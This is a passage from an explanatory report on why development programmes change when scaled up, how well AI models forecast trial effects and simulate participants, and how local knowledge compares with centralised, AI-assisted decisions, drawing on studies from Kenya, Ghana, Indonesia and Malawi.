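A programme's effects can depend on who runs it, because a large organization has to rely on staff whom the designers did not choose and cannot easily supervise. In Kenya, the government paid its contract teachers later than the NGO did and monitored schools less. In Bangladesh, a later analysis by some of the original researchers suggests that loan officers tended to offer migration loans to people who would have migrated anyway. Because the loans were still made, the programme could look successful in its own records while changing very little. Poor targeting may not be the whole explanation, because severe floods also hit northern Bangladesh in 2017.

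A national programme may change market prices, which a trial is often too small to do. If fifty families in a district receive hens, they can sell their eggs at the usual price, but if five thousand do, the price may fall and families who already kept hens will lose income. A trial with fifty families would miss both the lower price and the lost income.

Market-wide effects can also increase a programme's benefits, so an adviser cannot assume that they always reduce them. Dennis Egger and colleagues gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya. As recipients spent the money, their neighbours and local firms gained too, and prices hardly rose. Each dollar added about $2.50 to the local economy. Another trial in Bangladesh found that when more people left a village for seasonal work, wages rose for those who stayed. Market effects are therefore an unlikely explanation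 for the failure of No Lean Season.

A government programme can provoke political opposition that a pilot in a few dozen schools does not. In Kenya, the plan to hire 18,000 teachers on cheap, temporary contracts threatened the position of every permanent teacher. The teachers' union fought the plan, and the government eventually agreed to give the new teachers permanent jobs. The contracts were supposed to work partly because teachers who performed badly could lose their posts. Although the wording of the contract stayed the same, that incentive disappeared once teachers expected to keep their posts regardless.

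Political reaction is probably the hardest of these problems to predict from published trials, because a small trial is unlikely to provoke it. A well-informed official might have expected the union's response without reading any research.

Some programmes appear to weaken at scale only because the early results overstated their effects. Collins describes a study in which DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 trials run by two "nudge units" in the United States, which test small changes to things like letters and forms, with similar trials published in academic journals. The nudges in the journals raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for those run by the units. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70 percent of the gap. The American figures may not apply to development programmes, but when a pilot's effect shrinks at scale, the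 civil service may not be the cause.

Government delivery sometimes succeeds. In Nepal and the Philippines, Angrist and colleagues randomly assigned tutoring calls to government teachers or NGO instructors. Pupils gained 0.31 SD with the government teachers and 0.26 SD with the NGO instructors, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The calls added a short, well-defined task to a teacher's work and put nobody's job at risk. More than 80 percent of eligible teachers in Nepal wanted to take part.

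These teachers had a good deal of outside help. NGOs ran or supported the training, and managers checked data on the calls every week. The result shows that government teachers can do the work well, but a ministry that dropped the training and weekly checks to save money might not get the same effect. CGD's note suggests that researchers add a trial group to test a version the government could realistically afford, for instance using the kind of staff who would run the programme. A result from that group would be much more useful to a ministry than another result from the ideal version.

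### Which programmes carry over best

Vivalt's data suggest that at least the direction of the effect is fairly safe to predict for a few programmes. A forecast would get the sign of a new study's result right at least 90 percent of the time for the effects of bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For microfinance and financial-literacy training, it would do only slightly better than a coin toss on most outcomes.

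This fits the contrast between smallpox vaccination and village farming. A bed net keeps out mosquitoes the same way everywhere, and a conditional transfer pays families for the outcome that researchers measure. But a borrower has to find a profitable use for a loan, and whether they can depends on local customers, competitors and skills.

A programme can also carry over well because it adjusts to local conditions. The tutoring calls included a weekly test of each child's level, rather than relying on the assumption that third-grade pupils could subtract. The same design therefore suited pupils in the Philippines, where only 2 percent could divide at the start, and in India, where 24 percent could. This approach still needs somebody to make the calls properly, but in education, where pupils' needs differ so much, it may be more useful than looking for a programme that needs few support factors.

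The size of an effect may not carry over even when its direction does, as the estimates for conditional cash transfers and the tutoring calls both show. An AI system should therefore be much less confident about which of two programmes is better value than about whether each one helps, especially if a charity ran the trials and the ministry would deliver the programme.

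## Whether AI can forecast a programme's effect in a new place

To forecast what a programme will do in a particular district, an AI system has to estimate how far the effect there will differ from the average elsewhere. This ability is hard to test, because when a language model correctly forecasts the result of a published trial, that result may have been in its training data. Researchers now avoid this problem by testing models on trials whose results came out after the models' training ended.

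### Vivalt's test

Economists often file a public plan, called a pre-registration, before they run a trial, describing the programme, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. Vivalt gathered the plans for 39 studies whose findings first appeared in 2026, nearly all of them randomized trials. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, turned the plans into forecasting questions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the questions, both without access to the finished papers.

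Six models then answered the questions without internet access, giving a best estimate and a range for each effect. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff was 30 April 2026, so its score covers papers released from May onwards.

The models initially had 14,103 questions, but most had no matching figure in the finished paper. After Vivalt removed poor matches and results without enough information to convert them to SD units, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. GPT-6 Astra had 862 of these questions, from 21 papers.

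This filtering may have made the task easier. Researchers who report exactly what they planned to report probably run well-organized trials. Vivalt adds that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast, and errors tended to be smaller when the plan was longer. But the models had only their training and the plan to work from, whereas an AI adviser could look up similar trials first.

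### How accurate the forecasts were

Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts fell within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as vaccination, 0.053 SD is about 2.7 percentage points when half of people are vaccinated. That error is small by most standards, but it is about three-quarters of the average effect in ImpactAI's database, which is 0.07 SD.

Vivalt compared the models with two simple rules: always forecasting no effect, and always forecasting the average effect in the other papers. The table gives mean squared errors for papers released from May onwards.

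| Forecast | Mean squared error | With the trials' own chance error removed |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

The last column is the fairer measure because it corrects for chance error in the trials' reported effects, which would make even a perfect forecast of the true effect look wrong. On average, the squared gap between forecast and result is (f − θ)² + SE², where f is the forecast, θ the true effect and SE the trial's standard error. Vivalt therefore subtracted SE² for the 538 questions, from 19 papers, that had a standard error. On that measure, GPT-6 Astra's error was 55 percent lower than the error from using the other papers' average as the forecast.

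The oldest model, GPT-5.1, was clearly the worst, but the newer ones hardly differed. Claude Opus 4.6, trained on data up to August 2025, did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra. Better general-purpose models may therefore improve these forecasts only slowly, although 21 papers are too few to show a trend.

GPT-6 Astra's average error, 0.098 SD, was nearly twice the median because its forecasts for a few papers were far off. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, so one error of 0.50 SD adds as much to the total as 89 errors of 0.053 SD. In 16 combinations of paper and model, the typical error was more than 0.3 SD. GPT-6 Astra's score stays between 0.018 and 0.022 whichever paper Vivalt leaves out, so no single paper accounts for it. But a ministry makes one decision at a time, and the forecast it relies on could be one of the bad ones.

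The models' 80 percent intervals gave some indication of how far off a forecast might be. For five of the six models, the intervals contained the reported effect 75 to 83 percent of the time, and for GPT-5.1 they did so 65 percent of the time. Errors were also generally larger where the intervals were wider.

The models' advantage does not depend much on having seen findings early or on pilot data. A model might have seen some findings before its cutoff, for instance in a seminar abstract, so Vivalt excluded every paper with a known early disclosure. The models still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt dropped up to half of the papers, starting with the ones the models had forecast best. Without the studies whose plans contained pilot figures, GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the other papers.

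A more important omission is that Vivalt did not put the same questions to people. The models beat simple rules on these trials, but we don't know whether they would beat a panel of experts or a district officer.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, gave older models an easier task. They described 276 published field experiments to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to pick the true conclusion over its opposite and a statement of no relationship. It picked correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They asked each question 20 times. The model was right almost every time on 71 percent of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18 percent, so an official would rarely discover a mistake by asking again.

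Chen and colleagues suggest that the models struggled with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Their statistics only partly support this, because no topic had a significant effect on accuracy by itself. With the simpler of two prompts, GPT-4o was more often right about ethnicity when the conclusion was positive in tone. Only GPT-3.5, the oldest model they tested, showed a similar pattern for social norms. If newer models also lean towards positive conclusions, they could fail to predict that a programme will cause resentment between ethnic groups.

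### Comparison with an average of past trials

A ministry with an evidence database could forecast a programme's effect by averaging the results of earlier trials. Vivalt tested this method on 47 programme-outcome pairs from the older collection of 635 evaluations, each pair with at least three studies. Forecasting each study's result from the others gave a mean squared error of 0.095, more than four times GPT-6 Astra's.

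Much of that gap comes from a difference in effect sizes, not forecasting skill. The effects in the older collection were about 1.6 times as large as those in the new papers, and large effects leave more room for error. After Vivalt scaled the older effects down to match, the averaging method's error fell to 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's error was still 40 percent lower, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance with so few papers (p = 0.12). The evidence is a little stronger for the 32 papers released from February onwards, where four other recent models beat the rescaled average by a statistically significant margin.

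A skilled analyst could improve on a plain average by adjusting for the features of each study. To match GPT-6 Astra, the adjustment would have to explain at least about 40 percent of the between-site variation. In Vivalt's older data, the single most useful feature typically explained about 10 percent. The models probably have an advantage over averaging, but its size is uncertain because no one has tested both methods on the same trials.

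### Knowing programmes and knowing places

A forecaster could do well in Vivalt's test without knowing anything about places. In the between-site model, the true effect of programme p in place s is

θₚₛ = μₚ + uₚₛ

or the programme's average effect plus this place's difference from it. Suppose μₚ has a standard deviation of 0.15 SD across programmes, and τ is 0.10 SD. Forecasting the overall average every time would then give a mean squared error of 0.15² + 0.10², or 0.0325, which is about what the average of the other papers scored in the table's last column. A forecaster who knew each programme's average, and nothing at all about places, would score 0.10², or 0.01. That is better than GPT-6 Astra's 0.0145.

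The models' success could therefore come entirely from information about which kinds of programme tend to have larger effects, such as intensive tutoring compared with an email reminder. The comparison with past trials counts somewhat against this explanation, since averaging trials of the same programme already uses that information. But Vivalt's 2026 papers rarely test one programme in several places, so they cannot show whether a model would have predicted that phone tutoring would have seven times as large an effect in Uganda as in Botswana.

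The papers also provide little evidence about poor countries. At least eight of the 36 come from countries usually classed as low- or middle-income: two from India and one each from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Peru, Sierra Leone and Ukraine. Most of the other titles name no country, so the number may be higher. Several of the eight have little to do with development programmes. For example, *Where the Grass Seems Greener*, by Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, surveyed Argentine voters about how well populist and authoritarian governments manage the economy.

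Six of the eight papers are recent enough for GPT-6 Astra's sample, and they supply 356 of its 862 questions. But 319 of those come from the Brazilian study on the effects of reading professional news during an election. The other five papers supply only 37, including 15 from a trial of AI mathematics tutoring in Sierra Leone. Vivalt gives every paper equal weight, so the Brazilian study does not dominate the overall score. Even so, a ministry in a low-income country has very few results from places like its own.

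Some evidence suggests that models will do worse in unusual places. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compares life satisfaction in many countries with the levels that language models predicted. After adjustment for factors such as income and health, the actual differences between countries ranged from -2.1 to 1.0 points, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of zero. The models put Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, two of the least satisfied countries, only modestly below average. The paper covers life satisfaction rather than the effects of programmes. But if forecasts of effects have the same tendency, they will be least accurate in the districts that differ most from the rest, where a ministry most needs a forecast of its own.

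### Simulated participants in Ghana and Sweden

A language model can also forecast a trial's results by simulating its participants. Researchers describe each participant and any treatment they received, and the model predicts that person's response. The researchers then compare the simulated treatment and control groups as they would in a real trial.

This method has done well in the United States. The main study, published by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, covered 469 effects from 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's simulated effects were strongly correlated with the real ones and about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation held for studies that were not public when the model's training ended. But the simulations consistently exaggerated the size of effects, and they did less well on a second set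 of very large studies, though still about as well as experts. Americans' answers to survey questions are also very different from clinic visits in Ghana, so a ministry should be careful about applying these results.

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested the method on that kind of behaviour. They used two trials of ways to raise COVID-19 vaccination, with official records of who got the vaccine. In the first, researchers showed people in 234 villages in rural Ghana one of four short videos. One video offered about $3 to anyone who got vaccinated within six weeks, another offered about $10, a third gave a health message, and the fourth was a placebo. In the second trial, researchers offered some Swedish adults about $24 to get vaccinated and tried several nudges on others, such as a quiz about the vaccine.

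Batistoni and colleagues simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four smaller, freely downloadable models. Without extra training, the models' predictions of vaccination rates were often far off, by up to 75 percentage points in some groups. GPT-4o's predictions for the Ghanaian rates were off by between 47 and 72 points.

The team then fine-tuned the four smaller models by training them further on data from other vaccination studies. This removed the largest errors in the rates, but the estimated effects remained erratic. The four models estimated that the Swedish payment would change vaccination by 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The real effect was 4.7 points among the participants the team had held back for testing.

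Finally, the team fine-tuned the models on a pilot made up of a fifth of each trial's participants. Most of the predicted vaccination rates were then close to the real ones, but the models were reproducing the pilot's results, including its chance errors. The Swedish pilot showed a raw difference of only 1.6 points for the payment, and models tuned on the pilot alone predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points.

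The Ghanaian pilot was even more misleading. It covered only ten or eleven villages for each video. The $10 offer appeared to lower vaccination by about 7 points in the pilot, but raised it by about 11 in the villages held back for testing. The tuned models had mostly memorized which pilot villages had high rates, so little of what they had learned applied elsewhere. In both trials, a forecast that no treatment would have any effect was about as accurate as the tuned models, given how imprecise the trials were.

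Two models appeared to forecast well. GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, and one of the smaller models came within about 2 points of the Ghanaian effects on average. Both models date from after the trials were published, so their training data may have included the results.

The Ghanaian trial is also so small that chance differences between villages could produce an average error of as much as 14 points, even for someone who knew the true effects. Batistoni and colleagues therefore cannot show that the tuned models got the Ghanaian effects wrong, only that the models' close match on vaccination rates was no evidence that they had got the effects right.

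### Why the results differ

At least three differences between the studies by Vivalt and by Batistoni and colleagues could explain why their findings seem to conflict. One is that Vivalt's models forecast effects directly, while Batistoni's had to simulate individual people.

According to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), changing the treatment in the prompt can also change the person the model simulates, a problem that affects only simulations. If the prompt mentions that a child gets free lunches, the model may simulate a child from a poorer family. The comparison then mixes the effect of lunch with the effect of poverty, as if the researchers had never randomized. Stating the family's income in both versions of the prompt reduces the problem, but other characteristics may still differ if nobody thinks to specify them.

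Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show that realistic simulated answers are a poor guide to whether a model estimates effects accurately. They used language models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in a trial of 11 ways to change people's views and behaviour on climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions did, but their errors in estimating the effects were about twice as large. Showing a model real answers from similar people made its simulated answers more realistic but usually made its estimates of effects worse. In one case, the average error for behaviour rose from 8 to 44 points.

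Behaviour was the hardest outcome to predict. Among real participants, belief in climate change had little connection with willingness to do a task that would get trees planted, but the models predicted a much closer connection. A ministry relying on such a simulation might conclude that persuading parents of the value of school will also increase their children's attendance.

The studies also used models of different ages and sizes. Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and models small enough to retrain cheaply, and Li and Ji also used small models. Vivalt used the most capable models available in 2025 and 2026. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier model would simulate Ghanaian villagers badly, although the problem with imagined people might well remain.

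The third difference is that Vivalt measured accuracy across many studies, while Batistoni and colleagues looked at effects within one trial at a time. This would matter even if everyone used the same model and method. About 70 percent of the Swedish participants got vaccinated, so GPT-6 Astra's median error of 0.053 SD would be about 2.4 percentage points there. Forecasting no effect for all five treatments gives a typical error of 2.3 points. A forecaster could be very accurate across Vivalt's 21 papers and still not help a Swedish official choose between a payment and a quiz.

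Choosing what to study is more like Vivalt's task because the options can differ enormously, whereas choosing between two reasonable programmes for the same problem is usually more like the Swedish task. AI forecasts are already good enough to help a ministry draw up a shortlist, but there is much less evidence that they can pick the best programme from it.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

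Vivalt's forecasters also had help that a ministry's adviser would lack. They read plans by researchers who had already fitted a programme to a place. The plan for a Peruvian trial on food waste included figures from a census of the firms involved. A trial about HIV medication drew on an earlier population survey, and for one on corruption in Ukraine, researchers had tested the materials on 49 people. Before a model read these plans, somebody had chosen a suitable site, set the incentives and usually dropped the ideas that obviously would not work.

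This selection hides some of the most important failures. After J-PAL surveyed teenagers in Rwanda, it advised against the Kenyan lessons, so they were never trialled there and no result exists to test a forecast against. A ministry that asks an AI system about an unsuitable programme has no research team to stop it before it goes ahead. The system would have to notice the mismatch itself, perhaps from a one-page description of the district.

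Another difference is that Vivalt scored the forecasts against trial results, whereas a ministry needs to know what its own staff would achieve. Government programmes fell short by about 0.05 SD in Vivalt's older data, which is about as large as GPT-6 Astra's typical error in forecasting a trial. A model that forecast every trial perfectly could therefore still be wrong by that much about a government programme. It could correct for the average shortfall, but it would be harder to correct for a union blocking the whole reform, as happened with Kenya's contract teachers.

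A recommendation also depends on the difference between two forecasts, whose errors can add up. Suppose a system forecasts that school lunches will raise attendance by 0.12 SD and uniforms by 0.07 SD. If each forecast has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.12 SD, roughly what the table implies for GPT-6 Astra, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.12² + 0.12²), or 0.17 SD. Lunches would then be the better programme only about 62 percent of the time. The true percentage may be higher, because a few very large misses inflate the 0.12, and because some errors, such as too much optimism about every programme in a badly run district, would affect both forecasts equally and cancel out.

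An AI that recommends the programme with the highest forecast effect is also likely to overestimate that effect slightly. When GPT-6 Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 SD larger than another, the reported effects differed by only about 0.086 SD on average, so its highest forecasts tended to be somewhat too high.

Even with accurate forecasts, the ministry would have to choose how much risk to take. Vivalt ranked the effects once by the best estimate and again by the top of the 80 percent interval. Switching from the first ranking to the second replaced between 21 and 40 percent of the effects in the top tenth. A ministry funding a pilot might sensibly pick a programme that could turn out to be excellent, while one about to spend its whole budget might prefer a programme that is unlikely to fail. Vivalt also ranked the effects without considering cost, and treated 0.1 SD of attendance as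 equal in value to 0.1 SD of health.

### A test of AI recommendations

The cheapest useful test would hold the programme fixed and vary the place. Researchers planning to try the same school programme in, say, 30 districts across several countries could register AI forecasts for each district before they start. They would then check whether these forecasts were closer to the results than the programme's average effect in earlier trials. If not, the test would provide no evidence that the system can predict how the effect varies by place, however well it did in a test like Vivalt's. The forecasts have to come first because a model trained after the results are public may have them in its training data. For much the same reason, Batistoni and colleagues call for registering forecasts in advance, using models whose training data are known.

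This would still be a test of forecasts. To test recommendations, a government could randomize whether it follows the AI's advice. For each of several hundred districts, an AI system would receive the information officials normally have, but no researcher's plan, and recommend one programme from a list of those the ministry could afford. Officials would make their own choice separately. Where the two disagreed, a lottery would decide which choice to follow. Government staff would run the programmes, and the researchers would measure an outcome and a cost that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

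Districts where the AI and the officials agree can be left out of the comparison, which makes the test much cheaper. The average benefit of following the AI is

Δ = d × g

where d is the share of districts in which the two choices differ and g is the average gain from the AI's choice in those districts. Suppose they differ in 40 percent of districts and the AI's choices raise attendance there by 3 points more than the officials' choices. The benefit across all districts is then 1.2 points. If average attendance varies between districts with a standard deviation of 5 points, a trial needs about 44 districts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 3-point gain. The ministry would have to ask for advice on about 220 districts to find those 88. If it randomized every district without checking for disagreement, it would need more than 500.

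The result might take two years, and by then the AI system would probably be out of date. A government could partly solve this by assigning the programmes themselves to districts at random. Each adviser's record would then be the average outcome in the districts that received the programme it had recommended. Researchers could use the same data to score the officials, a panel of experts and any newer model that had not been trained on the results. But some districts would receive a programme that no adviser thought best for them, and a government might reasonably refuse to assign expensive or risky programmes this way.

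Either version would measure what a ministry gains from an AI recommendation when its own staff carry it out, mistakes included. A test in Kenya alone would show this only for Kenya, so several governments would need to take part, including some that researchers don't usually work with.

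## What local knowledge adds and whether AI can obtain it

An AI system in such a test would have only the information officials had recorded about each district. Residents know much more, but whether this gives them a lasting advantage depends on the kind of knowledge. A ministry could collect some of it with a short survey and may be unable to collect the rest however much it spends.

### Four kinds of local knowledge

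Some local knowledge consists of facts that nobody has written down, such as which teacher has stopped turning up or who decides what a child eats. More data could supply most of these. J-PAL's staff needed only two weeks to find out what Rwandan teenagers believed about HIV. But a survey covers only the questions somebody thought to ask, and neighbours can see things that a family may hide from officials.

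Practical skill is harder to collect. An experienced nurse may be able to predict which parents won't come back for a second vaccination but not explain how. A machine may be able to learn such a skill from enough recordings of skilled people at work, as happened with driving. For many policy decisions, though, an AI adviser needs evidence of whether local staff have the skill, rather than the skill itself. Clinic records of how many children return would be a reasonable guide.

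People also know what they want. Surveys and votes can measure their priorities, probably more reliably than a language model can guess them, since GPT-4o was far off about vaccination in rural Ghana. But more data cannot settle whose priorities should count when villagers disagree with each other or with the ministry.

Finally, local people are usually the first to hear news, such as that a bridge washed away last night or that the price of maize has doubled. Data can supply this only if it is updated continually, because a year-old survey may still describe the soil accurately but won't include a flood that happened since.

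### Hayek's argument

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes the classic case for leaving decisions to local people. Hayek accepts that a well-chosen panel of experts may hold the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among everyone in it. For example, one person knows that a machine is idle, and a shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty.

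Hayek gives two reasons why a central office can't gather all local knowledge. Statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the differences they drop may matter for a decision. Conditions also change from day to day, so when one supplier fails to deliver, another has to step in at once. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" should decide. That person knows little about the rest of the economy but can learn what they need from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without needing to know why.

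Prices are much more useful to a buyer of tin than to a district education officer. The officer can't learn from prices what school lunches achieved in Kenya, so leaving the choice to the district brings in local knowledge but no outside evidence. Language models also weaken Hayek's first reason, since they can read a letter of complaint without reducing it to a category in a table. They weaken his second reason less, because somebody still has to send the letter.

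### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI strengthens the case for central control in two ways. It turns local knowledge into something people can copy and send, for instance by digitizing archives or learning experts' rules of thumb from recordings of their work. It also lets the centre process far more information at once.

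Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each running a shop. Everyone makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and they later bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns the shop could carry on alone if the bargaining failed, so ownership raises the manager's share and the incentive to make the effort. A headquarters that owns both shops can run them as one system, which makes effort more productive.

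Let v be the value of a little more effort by a manager who has one shop and the support of headquarters. If headquarters runs both shops together, this rises to λv, where the coordination gain λ is at least 1. If the manager works alone, it falls to αv, where α measures local autonomy and lies between 0 and 1. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds to every possible grouping. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's incentive is

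λv/6 under central ownership

v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership

Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always tries harder when it owns the shops, so by Proposition 1 central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. If a manager's effort is worth 20 percent as much without headquarters (α = 0.2), central ownership is certain to be better when running the shops together raises the value of effort by more than 60 percent. It may be better even with a smaller gain, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

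Proposition 2 adds local knowledge, without which a shop produces nothing. If only the manager can hold this knowledge, owning the other shop no longer helps headquarters when it deals with one manager, because that shop is useless without its own manager. Under central ownership, the manager's incentive therefore loses the coordination gain and falls to v/6, while under local ownership it stays at v/6 + αv/2. Local ownership is then better, as Hayek thought. If AI lets headquarters acquire the knowledge, Proposition 1 applies again, and which form of ownership is better depends on λ and α.

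A third result deals with limited attention. With N managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 districts and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6 if a ministry can follow only 20 districts, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it follow all 100.

The model describes firms, but a ministry's districts don't bargain over a profit. The model also leaves out the possibility that a government will use what it learns from people against them, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do warn that centralizing economic power can centralize political power too.

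Their clearest evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and which varieties to promote. Walmart's central managers chose what every store would stock. These cases are impressive, but a till records most of the information a manager needs to run a cookie shop, and a village school has no comparable source of data.

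Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have an advantage in physical and social perception, in rare situations with little data, and in understanding unusual preferences. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves. That seems likely in general, but it may happen last in poor districts, where few people keep the records an AI would learn from.

### Whether AI sends knowledge outwards instead

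In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the model, Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to share. A restaurant chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of what its local managers do is already in the manual. AI could give an independent restaurant owner the demand forecasts that only a large company could once afford, and the owner might then do without a headquarters.

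For a ministry, this would mean giving the district officer the evidence from Kenya instead of sending the officer's knowledge to the capital. The officer would then have information that the prices in Hayek's argument don't convey. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could flow this way, but still expect central control to work better where coordination matters a lot.

Coordination between districts clearly matters for some decisions. A country needs one school examination, and two neighbouring districts can't sensibly run different campaigns against the same epidemic. It matters much less for choosing between lunches and uniforms, where each district could follow its own advice without harming the next. Goldfarb's argument also depends on wide access to good AI, and a district office without reliable electricity would gain little from it. His evidence on how fast AI is spreading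 comes largely from the United States.

### Whether the obstacle is the kind of knowledge

Other critics think Brynjolfsson and Hitzig misunderstand what local knowledge is. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, which AI can collect and process very well, from contextual knowledge, which exists only in the setting where people act on it. On this view, contextual knowledge isn't data, so collecting more data would not supply it.

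The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* illustrates the point with a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She responds to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from last time, but she could not list these cues. The essay draws on philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". It accepts that machines learned to drive without anyone writing the skill down, but argues that reading people's intentions is a different task. It also argues that the manager's judgement is sharper because her own reputation is at risk.

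This doesn't show that a machine would do worse. A bank could compare the manager's record of bad loans with a model's, and how either reached its decisions would matter little. Both works are also mainly about whether AI could replace markets, which a ministry choosing school lunches isn't trying to do.

The Cosmos Institute's better argument is that somebody has to decide what to record, and a system trained on those records is limited by that decision. A file on the loan might include the accounts and a transcript but not the pauses in the conversation. A report on the Tamil Nadu nutrition programme could leave out how much control mothers had over the food. Collecting more records of the same kind would not supply the missing information, but asking a different question might.

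In the essay's Walkman example, Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and customers discovered that they wanted one only after it went on sale. Parents who have never seen a school lunch programme may likewise misjudge how much they would value it. Surveying their priorities is still much better than nothing, but the ministry would learn more from a small trial.

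### Choosing aid recipients in Indonesia

Researchers have measured the value of local knowledge most directly in decisions about who should receive aid. These decisions are narrower than choosing a policy, but researchers can check each one against the household's measured consumption.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, ran an experiment with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods averaging 54 households. Each neighbourhood gave its poorest households a one-off payment of about $3 and was randomly assigned a method for choosing them. In a third of the neighbourhoods, officials recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof and whether it owned a motorbike, and a formula estimated its consumption from these facts. Economists call this a proxy means test.

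In another third of the villages, residents met and ranked all households from richest to poorest. For each household, a facilitator asked whether it was better off than the others, then pinned its card to a string hung across the room. The remaining villages held the same meeting, but officials then visited the households at the bottom of the ranking and used the formula to choose among them.

| Method | Households wrongly included or left out | Cost per village | Cost including villagers' time |
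|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 30% | $146 | $153 |
| Villagers' ranking | about 33% | $65 | $110 |
| Ranking, then formula | about 33% | $166 | $213 |

Villagers made slightly more errors than the formula, mostly about households near the poverty line, but they did at least as well at finding the very poorest. Alatas and colleagues calculated that with payments the size of those in Indonesia's national programme, the three methods would reduce poverty by about the same amount.

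Some of the apparent errors were disagreements about what poverty is. The government defined it by consumption, while villagers gave more weight to a household's ability to earn. For example, they considered widows poorer than other people who consumed the same amount. Their rankings also matched people's assessments of their own poverty more closely than the formula did. The villagers also had information the formula lacked, since their opinions of one another helped predict consumption even after the researchers accounted for everything in the formula.

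The combined method let villagers draw up the shortlist but left the final choice to the formula, so it discarded what they knew about how the households on it ranked. A system that used the villagers' ranking as another input to the formula might well do better than either alone, though the experiment did not test one.

Villagers were much happier when they chose the recipients themselves. There were 60 percent fewer complaints than with the formula, and village heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate. This matters in practice, since more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in an earlier national cash programme because of protests over who was on the list.

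The researchers also looked for capture by local elites. In half of the villages that held meetings, only a few leaders could attend, and the error rate was the same as in villages where everyone could. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to get the money than they would have been under the formula. This is reassuring, but a single payment of $3 may have been too small to be worth manipulating the lists for, and the organizers posted the lists in public. Tiredness was a bigger problem. Villagers were more accurate than the formula at the start of the meeting, but their accuracy fell as it went on, and the average meeting took an hour and 40 minutes.

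### Chiefs in Malawi

Local choice looks worse in Malawi if one judges it only by how well it reaches the poor. *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2020) examines two much larger programmes, one offering fertilizer and seed at a discount of about 98 percent and the other giving out food after a drought. Village chiefs largely decided who benefited. They inherit their positions, so nobody can vote them out, and the government did not check their choices.

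The researchers surveyed 1,559 households in 61 villages several times and compared the chiefs' choices with what a proxy means test would have chosen. The chiefs' mean squared error was 2 to 3.5 times as large as the test's. The chiefs also favoured their relatives when handing out food. This did little damage to the poor as a group, because the relatives were about as poor as everyone else, but it was unfair to the families who went without.

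The chiefs were more likely than the formula to help households that had recently suffered a flood, crop disease or the death of cattle, none of which shows up in a list of assets from two years before.

They also gave fertilizer to farmers who would gain more from it. Suppose one family would harvest 20 extra bags of maize and a poorer one only 5. If the first family gets the fertilizer and gives 8 bags to the second, both are better off than if the poorer family had received it. Basurto and colleagues found this pattern mainly in villages where people shared more than average, so poorer families were more likely to get part of the extra harvest. An evaluator who looked only at who received the vouchers would have counted such choices as mistakes.

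The comparison has limits. Nobody ran the proxy means test in these villages, and a real one would probably have had its own problems. The gains from fertilizer are farmers' own estimates. Chiefs elsewhere may also behave worse. Basurto and colleagues cite research from Sierra Leone which found that areas where few families competed for the chieftaincy are poorer today, even though people there respect their chiefs more.

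### Phone data in Togo

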